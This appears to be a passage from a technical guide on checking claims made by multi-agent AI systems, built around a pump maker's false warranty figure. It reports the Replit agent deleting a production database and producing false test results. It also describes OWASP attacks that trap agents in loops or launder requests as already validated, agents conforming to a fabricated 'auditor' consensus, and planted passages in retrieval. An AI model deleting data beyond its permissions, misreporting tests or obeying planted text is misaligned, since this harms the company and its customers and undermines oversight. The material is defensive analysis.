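The rule still has a gap if the quote form includes a free-text box. The agent could enter the correct two years in the warranty field and write "includes our five-year guarantee" in the comments. It could also make the promise in an email, which `IssueQuote` doesn't cover. In a safer design, the agent supplies only the order number, the quoting program inserts the warranty term from the record, and the form has no comments box.

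Emails need some free text, so the manufacturer can apply a "cite or stay silent" rule to them. Every sentence that states a product fact must cite an approved record, or the program removes it. As before, the shared memory doesn't count as an approved record. The rule is stricter than declining when unsure, because high confidence doesn't excuse a missing reference. For example, it would remove the claim about the P20's stainless-steel casing. The rule guarantees only that a reference is present, so a checker still has to compare the sentence with the record.

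### Do enforced rules work?

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, control robots or drive vehicles. The code tests covered 25 types of vulnerability, and the robot tests included hazards such as fire and electric shock. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task, and all violations of the law in the driving scenarios. Enforcing the rules added only milliseconds.

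These results are impressive, but the hazards were often easier for code to recognise than false statements are. Code can identify a command that deletes files from its text, but a false claim of a five-year warranty reads the same as a true one, so an enforced rule can block it only if its check has access to a reliable record. Such checks may also be slower, because fetching a record can take longer than inspecting a command.

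Wang and colleagues also had language models write the rules. The rules OpenAI's o1 wrote for robots had a precision of 95.56%, so nearly everything they flagged was hazardous, but their recall was 70.96%, so they missed about 29% of the hazards. The o1 rules also identified 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. A model can therefore write a useful first draft, but a person should look for the cases it leaves out.

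The tests should also count legitimate actions that the rules block. A rule that blocked every quote would prevent every false warranty, but it would also prevent the pump maker from making sales. To estimate the number of false alarms, the pump maker could run a new rule for a week in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

The Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 shows how enforced permissions can add protection that instructions alone lack. OWASP attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran outside a sandbox, and prompts that the system executed without validation. Even a clear instruction never to delete production data works only if the model correctly identifies the production database. If it misidentifies the database, it can break the instruction while reasoning that it is complying.

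The database would have rejected the command if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete production data. This restriction works without anyone having to judge whether the agent is hallucinating. It would not have prevented the false test results that OWASP also describes, so the company would still have needed to run its tests outside the agent's control.

### Limiting loops, damage and repeated failures

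An agent that reviews its own work may never stop, and agents that delegate can pass a task around in a circle. OWASP describes one attack that traps an agent in endless self-analysis, and another in which agents keep passing a request to one another until the system grants it as though it had already been validated. Even without an attack, the pump maker's agents could wrongly treat a request as already validated.

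Code can limit the number of rounds with a counter. When an agent delegates a task, it has to pass the counter on with it, because otherwise each new agent starts again from zero. If agents can delegate to several others at once, the system needs a limit on the total number of agents as well as on the number of levels. With three levels and three new agents per delegation, a single task can create 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 more agents.

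These limits control cost and stop an agent from repeating its own claim forever, but they don't verify the claim. If the lookup agent reviews "five years" twice without consulting the product record, the figure should still be treated as unverified when the reviews end. A workflow that automatically accepts the latest draft at the limit would approve the figure without checking it.

Reversible actions give the company time to find a mistake. The quote agent can save a quote as a draft before anyone sends it, the email program can hold messages for half an hour, and a database can mark a record as deleted without erasing it. The delay is useful only if something checks the action in the meantime. If no check is possible in time, the agent can leave out the doubtful part, for example by offering a price with the warranty "to be confirmed".

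Repeated failures should stop the workflow, because they may have a cause that the individual checks can't fix. Suppose three warranty checks for the P20 fail in one day. The shared memory may contain a false note, or the manufacturer may have extended the warranty without updating the record. The program should suspend quotes for the P20 and send both warranty figures to a person, while quotes for other pumps continue.

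The program has to count failures by product and claim, because counting them by agent would give each new agent a fresh set of attempts at the same false figure. However, this protection also lets anyone who can trigger three failures on purpose stop the sale of a product, so the program should also record who or what caused each failure.

### Human approval and its limits

Many of these rules end by sending something to a person, which works as a constraint only while that person has time to examine the evidence. At four minutes each, the 135 claims that the checker flagged in the earlier example would take nine hours to review. If that many arrive every day and one reviewer works eight hours without a break, 15 claims will be left over each day, and the backlog will reach 150 after two working weeks.

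The easiest way to catch up is to approve claims without reading them. Of the 135 flagged claims, 95 are true, so a reviewer who approves everything will be right 70% of the time and may not notice the problem. But they will also approve all 40 false claims that the checker caught. Even a more careful reviewer who wrongly approves only 30% of the false claims will let 12 through, more than the ten that the checker missed.

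OWASP points out that users' trust in an agent makes them less sceptical of its answers, so lack of time isn't the only problem. The lawyer had the final say over Claude's corrected brief, but his approval added no protection because he filed it without reading it.

OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions, spreading the review work among several people and limiting the number of notifications. The limit on notifications needs a rule for claims that exceed it. If 135 claims need review in a day and reviewers can handle 120, the other 15 must stay blocked until somebody has time for them. If the program releases them automatically, the safeguard will be weaker on busy days, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the queue.

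OWASP also suggests short AI-written explanations to help reviewers decide faster, but these could spread the original error. If the lookup agent explains that "the P20's five-year warranty is confirmed in memory", the reviewer gets a clear and convincing account of a false claim. It would be safer to show the claim next to the product record and have code highlight the difference. The reviewer could then probably decide in less than four minutes without relying on the agent's description.

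A claim's record must also include any earlier rejection. OWASP recommends flagging high-risk outputs that a reviewer first denied and later approved. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a certain false claim, independently of the others. If the agent can submit it to three different reviewers, the chance that at least one approves it is 49%. The system should therefore accept a resubmission only with new evidence, and show the next reviewer the earlier decision.

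Risk-based review makes better use of limited time, and a program can judge the risk of an action more easily than the risk of a claim. Before the quote agent acts, the program already has data on the price, the number of recipients and whether the company can withdraw the offer. A quote for one spare seal could go out after an automatic record check, while a contract for 500 pumps could also require human review.

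Code should settle whatever claims it can before the queue reaches a reviewer. If record lookups resolve 90 of the 135 flagged claims, the reviewer needs three hours for the other 45. Grouping items that share a source saves more time. Suppose the five-year note has led to 200 draft emails. Reviewing them one by one would take more than 13 hours, and a tired reviewer might approve some of them. If provenance records link the emails to the note, the reviewer can reject the warranty figure once, in four minutes, and the program can block all 200.

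## Comparing answers from several models

Human reviewers have limited time, so designers often use models to check claims instead. They can ask one model the same question several times, take a vote among different models, have a separate model judge the answers, or have several models debate. All four methods treat agreement as a sign of truth, which works only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

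### Sampling one model several times

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency involves running the model on a problem several times and keeping the most common final answer. This method suits calculations and other problems with short answers, where a slip in one attempt probably won't recur in the next.

Taking more samples makes the model's most likely answer win the vote more often, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 45% of the time. A majority of three independent samples is right 42.5% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

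SelfCheckGPT checks longer texts for errors by flagging content that differs between samples. Jamshidi and colleagues explain that it assumes a model's answers are stable for facts it has learned and vary when it hallucinates. The method needs no outside source, which makes it useful for claims that no record covers, such as one about the P20's stainless-steel casing.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, expresses the variation as a number. The program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates:

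H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the lookup agent answers "How long is the P20's warranty?" ten times, without a note or a record to read:

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | "Two years" four times, "24 months" once | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Five years | "Five years" three times | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Three years | "Three years" twice | 0.2 | 0.464 |
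| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.485 |

The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same and 3.32 if all ten differ, so 1.485 is a fairly clear sign of guessing. Grouping answers by meaning matters because counting "24 months" separately from "two years" would raise the score to 1.85.

If the agent reads the false note in shared memory first, all ten answers are "five years" or "60 months", so they form one group with p = 1. The entropy is 0, the best possible score. A misconception that the model learned in training would have the same effect. Such stable errors aren't rare, since GPT-5 still answered 14% of questions wrongly under the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues.

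### What independence adds to a vote

Designers add different models to catch errors that one model makes consistently. Voting suits claims with a fixed set of verdicts, such as "supported" and "unsupported", because a program can count the verdicts. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* compares using several models to sending three engineers to check a bridge, and argues that such redundancy requires diversity.

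Suppose three checkers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Now suppose that half the time the three share one draw, perhaps because they learned from the same web page. They are then all right together (80%) or all wrong together (20%). The majority is right less often:

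0.5 × 0.896 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.848

The effect on shared misses is much larger. With independent errors, two given checkers both accept a false claim 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With the shared draw, they both accept it 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12% of the time.

| Outcome | Independent errors | One shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Two given checkers both accept a false claim | 4% | 12% |
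| All three accept a false claim | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| At least one rejects a true claim | 48.8% | 34.4% |

Unanimous approval is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. If 5% of all claims are false, 1.3% of the claims that a single checker accepts are false. Among claims that three checkers all accept, 0.08% are false if the checkers are independent, but 0.83% are false with the shared draw.

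Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Even a very large panel would be right at most 90% of the time, because a shared draw is still wrong 20% of the time. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026) proves a related limit for a simplified model of agents that influence one another. When each agent attends to only a small part of what it sees, the group is worth a limited number of independent opinions, however many agents join.

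### How often models make the same mistake

Engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

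*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs of models on the HELM leaderboard, which covered 71 models, matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

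When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. Two apparently unrelated models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy:

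similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

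Some of this may come from wrong answer keys. If two good models both give the true answer to a mislabelled question, the test counts it as a shared error, and better models will do this more often. This explanation works less well for *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which looked at 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged fairly evenly across the questions from about 23% to 100%. A wrong key could explain the questions on which all the models agreed, but not the many on which they were split between several answers.

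*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote rejected a correct answer given by at least one model.

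This comparison favours the best model, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been marked. But a company with a labelled test set can identify the best model, and may then do better with that model alone than with the whole panel.

### A separate model as judge

Votes are hard to count when the answers are paragraphs. Such cases suit a judge, a model that reads an answer and rates or accepts it. A judge often needs only one extra call.

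A judge that relies on its own knowledge mostly compares the answer with the one it would have given. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would also have given. The judges also underrated more accurate models, since a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers without seeing a reference solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the small Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

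Choosing a judge from another company reduces this bias at best. Giving the judge evidence that the first model didn't have, such as the P20's product record, is a better remedy. Evidence that everyone has already seen is less useful. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the majority or a judge decided, even though the judge could see the original material. According to the paper, agents' different explanations may all rest on the same unverified connection between facts.

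### Does debate beat a vote?

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own. After one or more rounds, a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Unlike a simple vote, a debate gives an agent with a good argument a chance to persuade the others. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate could improve accuracy.

Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found the opposite when copies of one model debated without guidance on how to argue. On hard benchmarks, the debates often did worse than a model working alone. Agents gave up their own reasoning for their peers' most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%. The debates also raised agreement to as high as 90.1% as accuracy fell, so a system that treated agreement as confidence would have become more confident in worse answers.

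Mixing models may not help if most of them come from one family. *The Inverse-Wisdom Law* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports 12,804 trials on three benchmarks of agent tasks. When most agents in a group came from one model family, adding agents made wrong courses of action more stable without making the right answer more likely.

Models can also be persuaded for bad reasons. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested an agent that had to decide on behalf of a group. Its accuracy fell when it faced more opponents, more capable opponents, or longer arguments. A five-paragraph defence of the five-year warranty may therefore be more persuasive than a one-line defence of two years.

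On this evidence, debate isn't a reliable improvement on a vote. It should suit problems where one agent can point to something the others can verify, such as a failed test or a broken step in a proof. It appears less suitable when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that such groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than one agent that had all the evidence. Making the agents more sceptical led them to suppress correct objections. When evidence is scattered, it is probably better for code to collect it and give all of it to one model.

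### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can conform to a majority without being given any arguments. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, August 2026), and Dolan (2026) describes their experiment in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. Each agent held one of two meaningless opinions. The program repeatedly showed an agent everyone's current opinion and asked it to choose again, without telling it to agree. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always became unanimous, while GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

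Most models followed the majority less strongly in larger groups. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reports that the largest group that could still reach consensus was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A panel of three to ten checkers is far below these limits, so its small size does not protect against checkers following the majority.

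Neither opinion was right in that study, so conforming did not make the answers less accurate. In a preprint, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia tested models on questions with clear answers, such as which of two lines matches a third in length. Dolan reports that the models were always right when answering alone but began to give the wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". A checker might likewise defer too readily to a verdict from an agent called "senior auditor".

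In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked without seeing other agents' choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in half of those groups the most popular songs also came first in the list.

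Every model's choices shifted from the ones it made independently when it could see the counts. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the groups with sorted lists predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Reasoning models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 followed it to nearly the same degree as people in an earlier experiment. That comparison is rough because the people chose from different songs in a different format. Choosing a song also has no correct answer, and an agent might reasonably treat popularity as information about quality.

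A Waterloo paper, described in the alphasignalai newsletter's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*, shows a clearer sign of harm. The prompt stated that other models, called auditors, had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. In one set of coding tasks, the model's written reasoning scored 0.71 out of 1 for validity, but its final answers were right only 21% of the time. The auditors existed only in the prompt, so one sentence claiming earlier approval was enough to mislead the model.

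### Why the first answer should be blind

Suppose the second and third checkers see the first one's verdict. Each copies it half the time and otherwise judges independently, with the usual 80% accuracy. If the first checker is right, the majority is right 99% of the time, but if the first is wrong, the majority recovers only 16% of the time:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.824

The company has paid for three checkers and gained 2.4 percentage points over using one. If all three had answered before seeing any verdict, the gain would have been 9.6 points.

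Asking agents to ignore one another is a poor substitute. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that agents switched answers most often when they had little confidence in their own and their peers seemed confident, and that prompt instructions had minimal effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also cites work linking an agent's confidence in its first answer to how much it conforms later. A checker is likely to be unsure about claims involving an unfamiliar product, and therefore easy to sway.

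The program should therefore save every checker's verdict before showing any verdict to the other checkers. The prompt should leave out labels such as "verified" and any mention of earlier approvals. If a discussion follows, a checker should be able to change its verdict only by citing evidence, and the program should keep the original vote. If the panel moves from two against one to unanimity without new evidence, the company has learned nothing new.

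### Disagreement as an alarm

The best argument for comparing models is that disagreement reveals an error, even when agreement is not evidence that an answer is correct. If one checker gives the P20's warranty as two years and another gives it as five, at least one must be wrong, however similar their training was. The system can then stop and look up the record.

In the Colombian results, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so a system that stopped whenever they disagreed would have let through a wrong answer on at most that share, compared with 15.7% for the majority vote. It would also have raised many false alarms, because a single weak model could stop a correct answer. A smaller panel of good models would raise fewer.

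Comparing answers from several models works best where errors are fairly random and no authoritative record exists, for instance when models read blurred invoices or summarise long reports. It helps little in the P20 case, because the agents all rely on the same note.

### Setting up a panel

Using different model families is sensible but usually reduces shared errors less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues found that when two models came from the same company, their agreement on errors rose by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and by 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. These differences are small next to the average agreement rates of 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM.

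The pump maker can measure the overlap by giving two checkers 200 claims that it knows to be false. If each accepts 40 and their errors are independent, about eight claims would be accepted by both. If both accept 24, as in the shared-draw example, the second checker adds much less than its accuracy suggests, and a less accurate checker that makes different mistakes might be a better choice.

Giving checkers different evidence usually matters more than using different models. For example, one checker can read the product record and another the signed contract, provided neither document came from the agents. Comparing the two documents is a separate task, and they may also draw on the same source.

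The panel also needs a rule for ties. An odd number of checkers prevents a tie only if each must accept or reject, but a good checker can also answer "unknown". Three checkers could also propose three different warranties. In either case, the claim should stay blocked until code or a person settles it, because picking a winner at random would be a guess and would hide the useful warning that the checkers disagree.

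When a mistake would be expensive, the company can require every checker to approve a claim. With the shared draw, this rule lets through 10.4% of false claims, compared with 15.2% for a majority and 20% for a single checker. But it also blocks 34.4% of true claims, so it only makes sense when the company can resolve blocked claims cheaply.

The number of calls varies widely between designs. A three-model vote takes three calls per claim, and ten samples take ten, plus the work of grouping them. A debate between three agents with two rounds of revision takes nine, and the later calls are longer because each agent reads the others' arguments. Using more computation doesn't guarantee a better result. *The Limits of Crowd Wisdom*, from gentic.news, reports a February 2026 study in which polling several models didn't improve truthfulness, even with 25 times the computation.

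A majority vote can still be worth paying for when the checkers' errors partly overlap. Suppose a call costs one cent and the company checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. One checker misses ten false claims, and a majority of three with the shared draw misses 7.6. The extra 2,000 calls cost $20 and prevent 2.4 misses, which would save $720 if each false warranty cost $300. If all 50 false claims came from one note that every checker had read, the extra $20 would probably save nothing.

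## Comparing several outside sources

Outside sources can supply facts that none of the models on a panel has seen. But websites copy one another, so a checker that counts pages may count the same mistake several times. The value of multi-source checking depends on which sources are authoritative on a fact and how many of them established it independently.

### From a question to a decision

Suppose a customer asks about the P20's warranty. A program that compares sources would go through these steps:

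1. **Decide which source is authoritative for this kind of fact.** This should happen before the search, so that the answers can't influence the choice.
2. **Retrieve from separate places**, such as the product database, sales contracts and dealers' websites. As before, the search should use the product number and leave out the disputed figure.
3. **Trace each statement to its origin.** A dealer may have taken the figure from a brochure, whose writer took it from the product database.
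4. **Group the copies.** Ten dealers who used the same brochure count as one source.
5. **Compare dates and scope.** "Five years" might be correct for older pumps or for one country.
6. **Accept the claim, reject it or report the conflict.**

Authority depends on the exact question, even for a single pump:

| Question | Best source | Weaker sources |
|---|---|---|
| What warranty does a new P20 have? | The manufacturer's current product record | Dealers' pages, reviews, agents' notes |
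| What warranty did this customer buy? | The signed contract | The current product record |
| Is the casing stainless steel? | The engineering specification | The brochure |
| Does the P20 fail less often than rival pumps? | No single source; independent tests and repair data | The manufacturer's advertising |

For the first question, the program should trust the product record over any majority of outside sources. The manufacturer sets the warranty, so a dealer can learn it only from the manufacturer. If fifty dealers' pages list five years and the record lists two, the program should answer two. It should also alert somebody, because the record may be out of date. That person would check the approved warranty terms, regardless of how many dealers disagree with the record. No such record exists for a comparison with rival pumps, so several independent sources are much more useful there.

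Language models don't reliably apply rules like these by themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, products and organisations, and attributed each version to a different source. The models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media. However, repeating the less credible version could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. When the models could also answer that the conflict was unresolvable, most still usually picked a version, even without any information about the sources.

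### What copying does to the evidence

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone checks it, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each independent source is four times likelier to report the claim if it is true than if it is false (say, 80% against 20%). Every report then multiplies the odds by four:

odds after n independent reports = (1/9) × 4ⁿ

One independent report raises the probability to 30.8%, two raise it to 64.0%, three to 87.7% and five to 99.1%. But five copies of one source multiply the odds by four only once, so the probability stays at 30.8%. A program that counted the copies as independent sources would assign a probability of 99.1% to a claim that is probably false.

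Even a small chance of hidden copying makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a false claim reached all five sources from a common origin. The chance of all five reporting a false claim then rises from 0.03% to about 1%, and their agreement raises the probability that the claim is true to only about 78%.

Database researchers studied copying between sources long before AI agents existed. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes statistical models that detect copying by comparing the values that sources share. In a case study, accounting for both copying and accuracy made it significantly easier to find the true values. Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence of copying. If two dealers both list a 14 kg pump at 41 kg, they probably didn't make the same typing error independently. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) warns that detection can become ineffective when sites copy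 from a good source, because there are few mistakes to compare. Copying can also be indirect, with several sites using one source or passing a fact along a chain. AI rewriting probably makes copying harder to spot, because the wording no longer matches.

### When AI-written pages become sources

Lily Ray, who works in search marketing, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for news about her field. As she recounts in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, Perplexity described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that never happened. It cited two pages from marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-generated. ChatGPT and Google's AI search features later described the update as real too.

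Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated sites rewrite it, and their pages then become citations. She doesn't establish which page came first. But the first step of the procedure would have caught the error, because Google is the authority on its own updates and had announced nothing of the kind.

AI systems can repeat a false claim even when only one site makes it. In January 2026, Ray deliberately published an article on her blog about another invented update. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, repeated the claim, although hers was the only site making it. ChatGPT repeated it too, but with a note that it didn't match Google's official communications. A BBC journalist got a similar result with a false article about himself. Google responded that "data voids", subjects on which little has been written,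 can lead to worse results.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, measured how often ChatGPT cites AI-written pages. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved text.) They ran the pages it cited for about 1,000 questions through GPTZero, an AI-text detector. GPTZero classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. These figures may not hold for other questions, because the sample consists mostly of requests to compare products, businesses or places, where the share was higher. Detectors also make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate.

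Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, then had models turn their own answers into articles and use those articles as sources in later rounds. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. A single article could be enough to make answers more uniform. In one set of 101 comparison questions, the model's ten answers to a question all named the same items for 3% of questions at first, and for 22.8% after one of its own articles replaced one source. The models cited their own articles disproportionately often, even when the researchers controlled for quality.

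The surviving answer wasn't necessarily the best one, since different names survived when the researchers repeated a simulation. Sampling the model several times wouldn't reveal this, nor does it reveal the false note. However, the simulations may overstate the speed of the process because nobody published anything new during them.

Search engines can amplify the effect. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took ten real web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 AI-written ones. By the end, AI-written pages made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results. The answers stayed about as accurate, at 68% to 70%. The AI-written pages were blends of the original ten and were correct more often (67% against 52%), so this isn't surprising. But blending existing pages produces hardly any new evidence, so a checker that counted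 the new pages would have become more confident for no good reason.

In a second test, the researchers added deliberately misleading pages. BM25, an older keyword-based ranking method, gave these pages 19% of the top ten places, while a language model used for ranking kept nearly all of them out of the top ten.

### Answering from each document separately

If a system puts every retrieved document into one prompt, a single false page can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, RobustRAG, that prevents this. The model first answers the question from each passage separately, or marks the passage as unhelpful. For multiple-choice questions, a program then picks the most common answer. For other questions, it can count how many answers contain each keyword and discard the rare keywords. The model then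 writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A false passage can therefore change only one of the separate answers, however persuasive it is. If an attacker has planted k′ passages, and the leading answer from the other passages is more than k′ votes ahead of the next, nothing the attacker writes can change the winner. Suppose one of ten passages about the P20 is planted, and the other nine give six votes for "two years", two for "five years" and one for "I don't know". The lead is four votes, so the one planted passage can't overturn it.

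The guarantee holds only when useful, genuine passages outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested it with one planted passage in ten. When five in ten were planted, guaranteed accuracy fell to zero.

On 100 short-answer questions about recent news, the keyword version with the model Mistral-7B was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever one planted passage contained. In simulated attacks, the system gave the planted answer at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% without the defence.

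The drawbacks were larger in other cases. A version of RobustRAG that combines the model's predictions for each next token lost seven percentage points on the same news questions. For biographies, Mistral's quality score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, criticise RobustRAG for losing information when it reduces answers to keywords. Like RobustRAG, their method answers from each document separately, but it then tests every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another and gives the model the full text of those documents. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

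For example, suppose pages 1 and 2 give the P20's warranty as two years, page 3 gives it only as more than one year, and pages 4 and 5 give it as five years. Pages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are pages 3, 4 and 5. The program keeps the first set because its pages rank higher.

The guarantee for this method applies only if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction check rarely fails. Even then, it means only that the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks as the number of documents grows. The model that Shen and colleagues used to detect contradictions was about 91% accurate on an ordinary test, but only 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

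A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has an even less intuitive limit. It forms many small combinations of the retrieved texts and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the vectors. With 20% of the texts poisoned, the method was 71% accurate on the MS MARCO dataset, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

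The guarantee holds only if most combinations contain only clean texts. Ten texts form 45 pairs. If two texts are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough. If three are poisoned, only 21 pairs are clean, so the condition fails even though seven of the ten texts are clean. Even when the condition is met, the theorem only limits how far the poisoned texts can shift the combined vector, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The paper also relies on a separability assumption, despite its earlier claim that it doesn't need a clear separation between clean and poisoned texts.

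All three guarantees count documents regardless of their origin. Even without an attacker, the number of wrong documents can exceed the permitted limit, for instance if six of ten retrieved pages repeat a faulty brochure. The program should therefore group copies before the vote, so that each group counts as one vote. If the other four pages are independent and all give the correct warranty of two years, that answer wins 4–1 after grouping instead of losing 6–4.

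### Weighting sources by reliability

An ordinary vote among sources gives a careless blog as much weight as a technical manual. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives reliable sources more weight and estimates their reliability without human fact-checking. The program starts with equal weights and takes a vote on each of a set of test questions. It then scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers, adjusts the weights and votes again, repeating these steps until the weights settle.

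In one example, the question was when season eight of the television series *Shameless* would return. Three of the six sources had no answer, two said November 2018 and one said November 2017. The two that said 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the one that said 2017 had 0.89. Each source's weight is 6 × reliability − 1, which gives 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34. The correct answer, November 2017, therefore wins by 4.34 to 1.48, although it would have lost an ordinary vote.

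The estimates were also fairly close for real sources. The method put a politician's reliability at 0.175, and fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of the politician's collected claims true. It judged about 95% of those claims correctly, but only about 80% of the posts from a breaking-news account on X, because few other sources had covered such recent events. Hwang and colleagues warn that specialised subjects cause the same problem, and that a good source can suddenly become unreliable, for instance if someone hacks its account.

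Copying could also mislead this method. If five of nine sources republish the same brochure, they will agree with one another, outvote the other four and receive high weights. Grouping copies is therefore as necessary before estimating reliability as before voting.

### Conflicts in which both sides are right

Two sources can disagree without either being wrong. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test of 500 ambiguous questions. It mixes documents supporting valid answers with false and irrelevant ones, and some valid answers have more support than others. The best existing method tested scored only 32.6 out of 100.

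The researchers' own method, MADAM-RAG, assigns one agent to each document. Another model summarises the answers, which the agents can revise over several rounds. On two older tests, the method improved on existing ones by up to 11.4 percentage points for ambiguous questions and up to 15.8 points for misleading documents. On RAMDocs, a large gap remained, especially when support for the answers was uneven.

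*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) points out that typical test collections contain only supporting documents, which makes systems look better than they are. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) tests whether systems mistake complementary facts for conflicting ones, using questions that require several facts from different documents. A conflict detector shouldn't block an answer just because its sources provide different facts.

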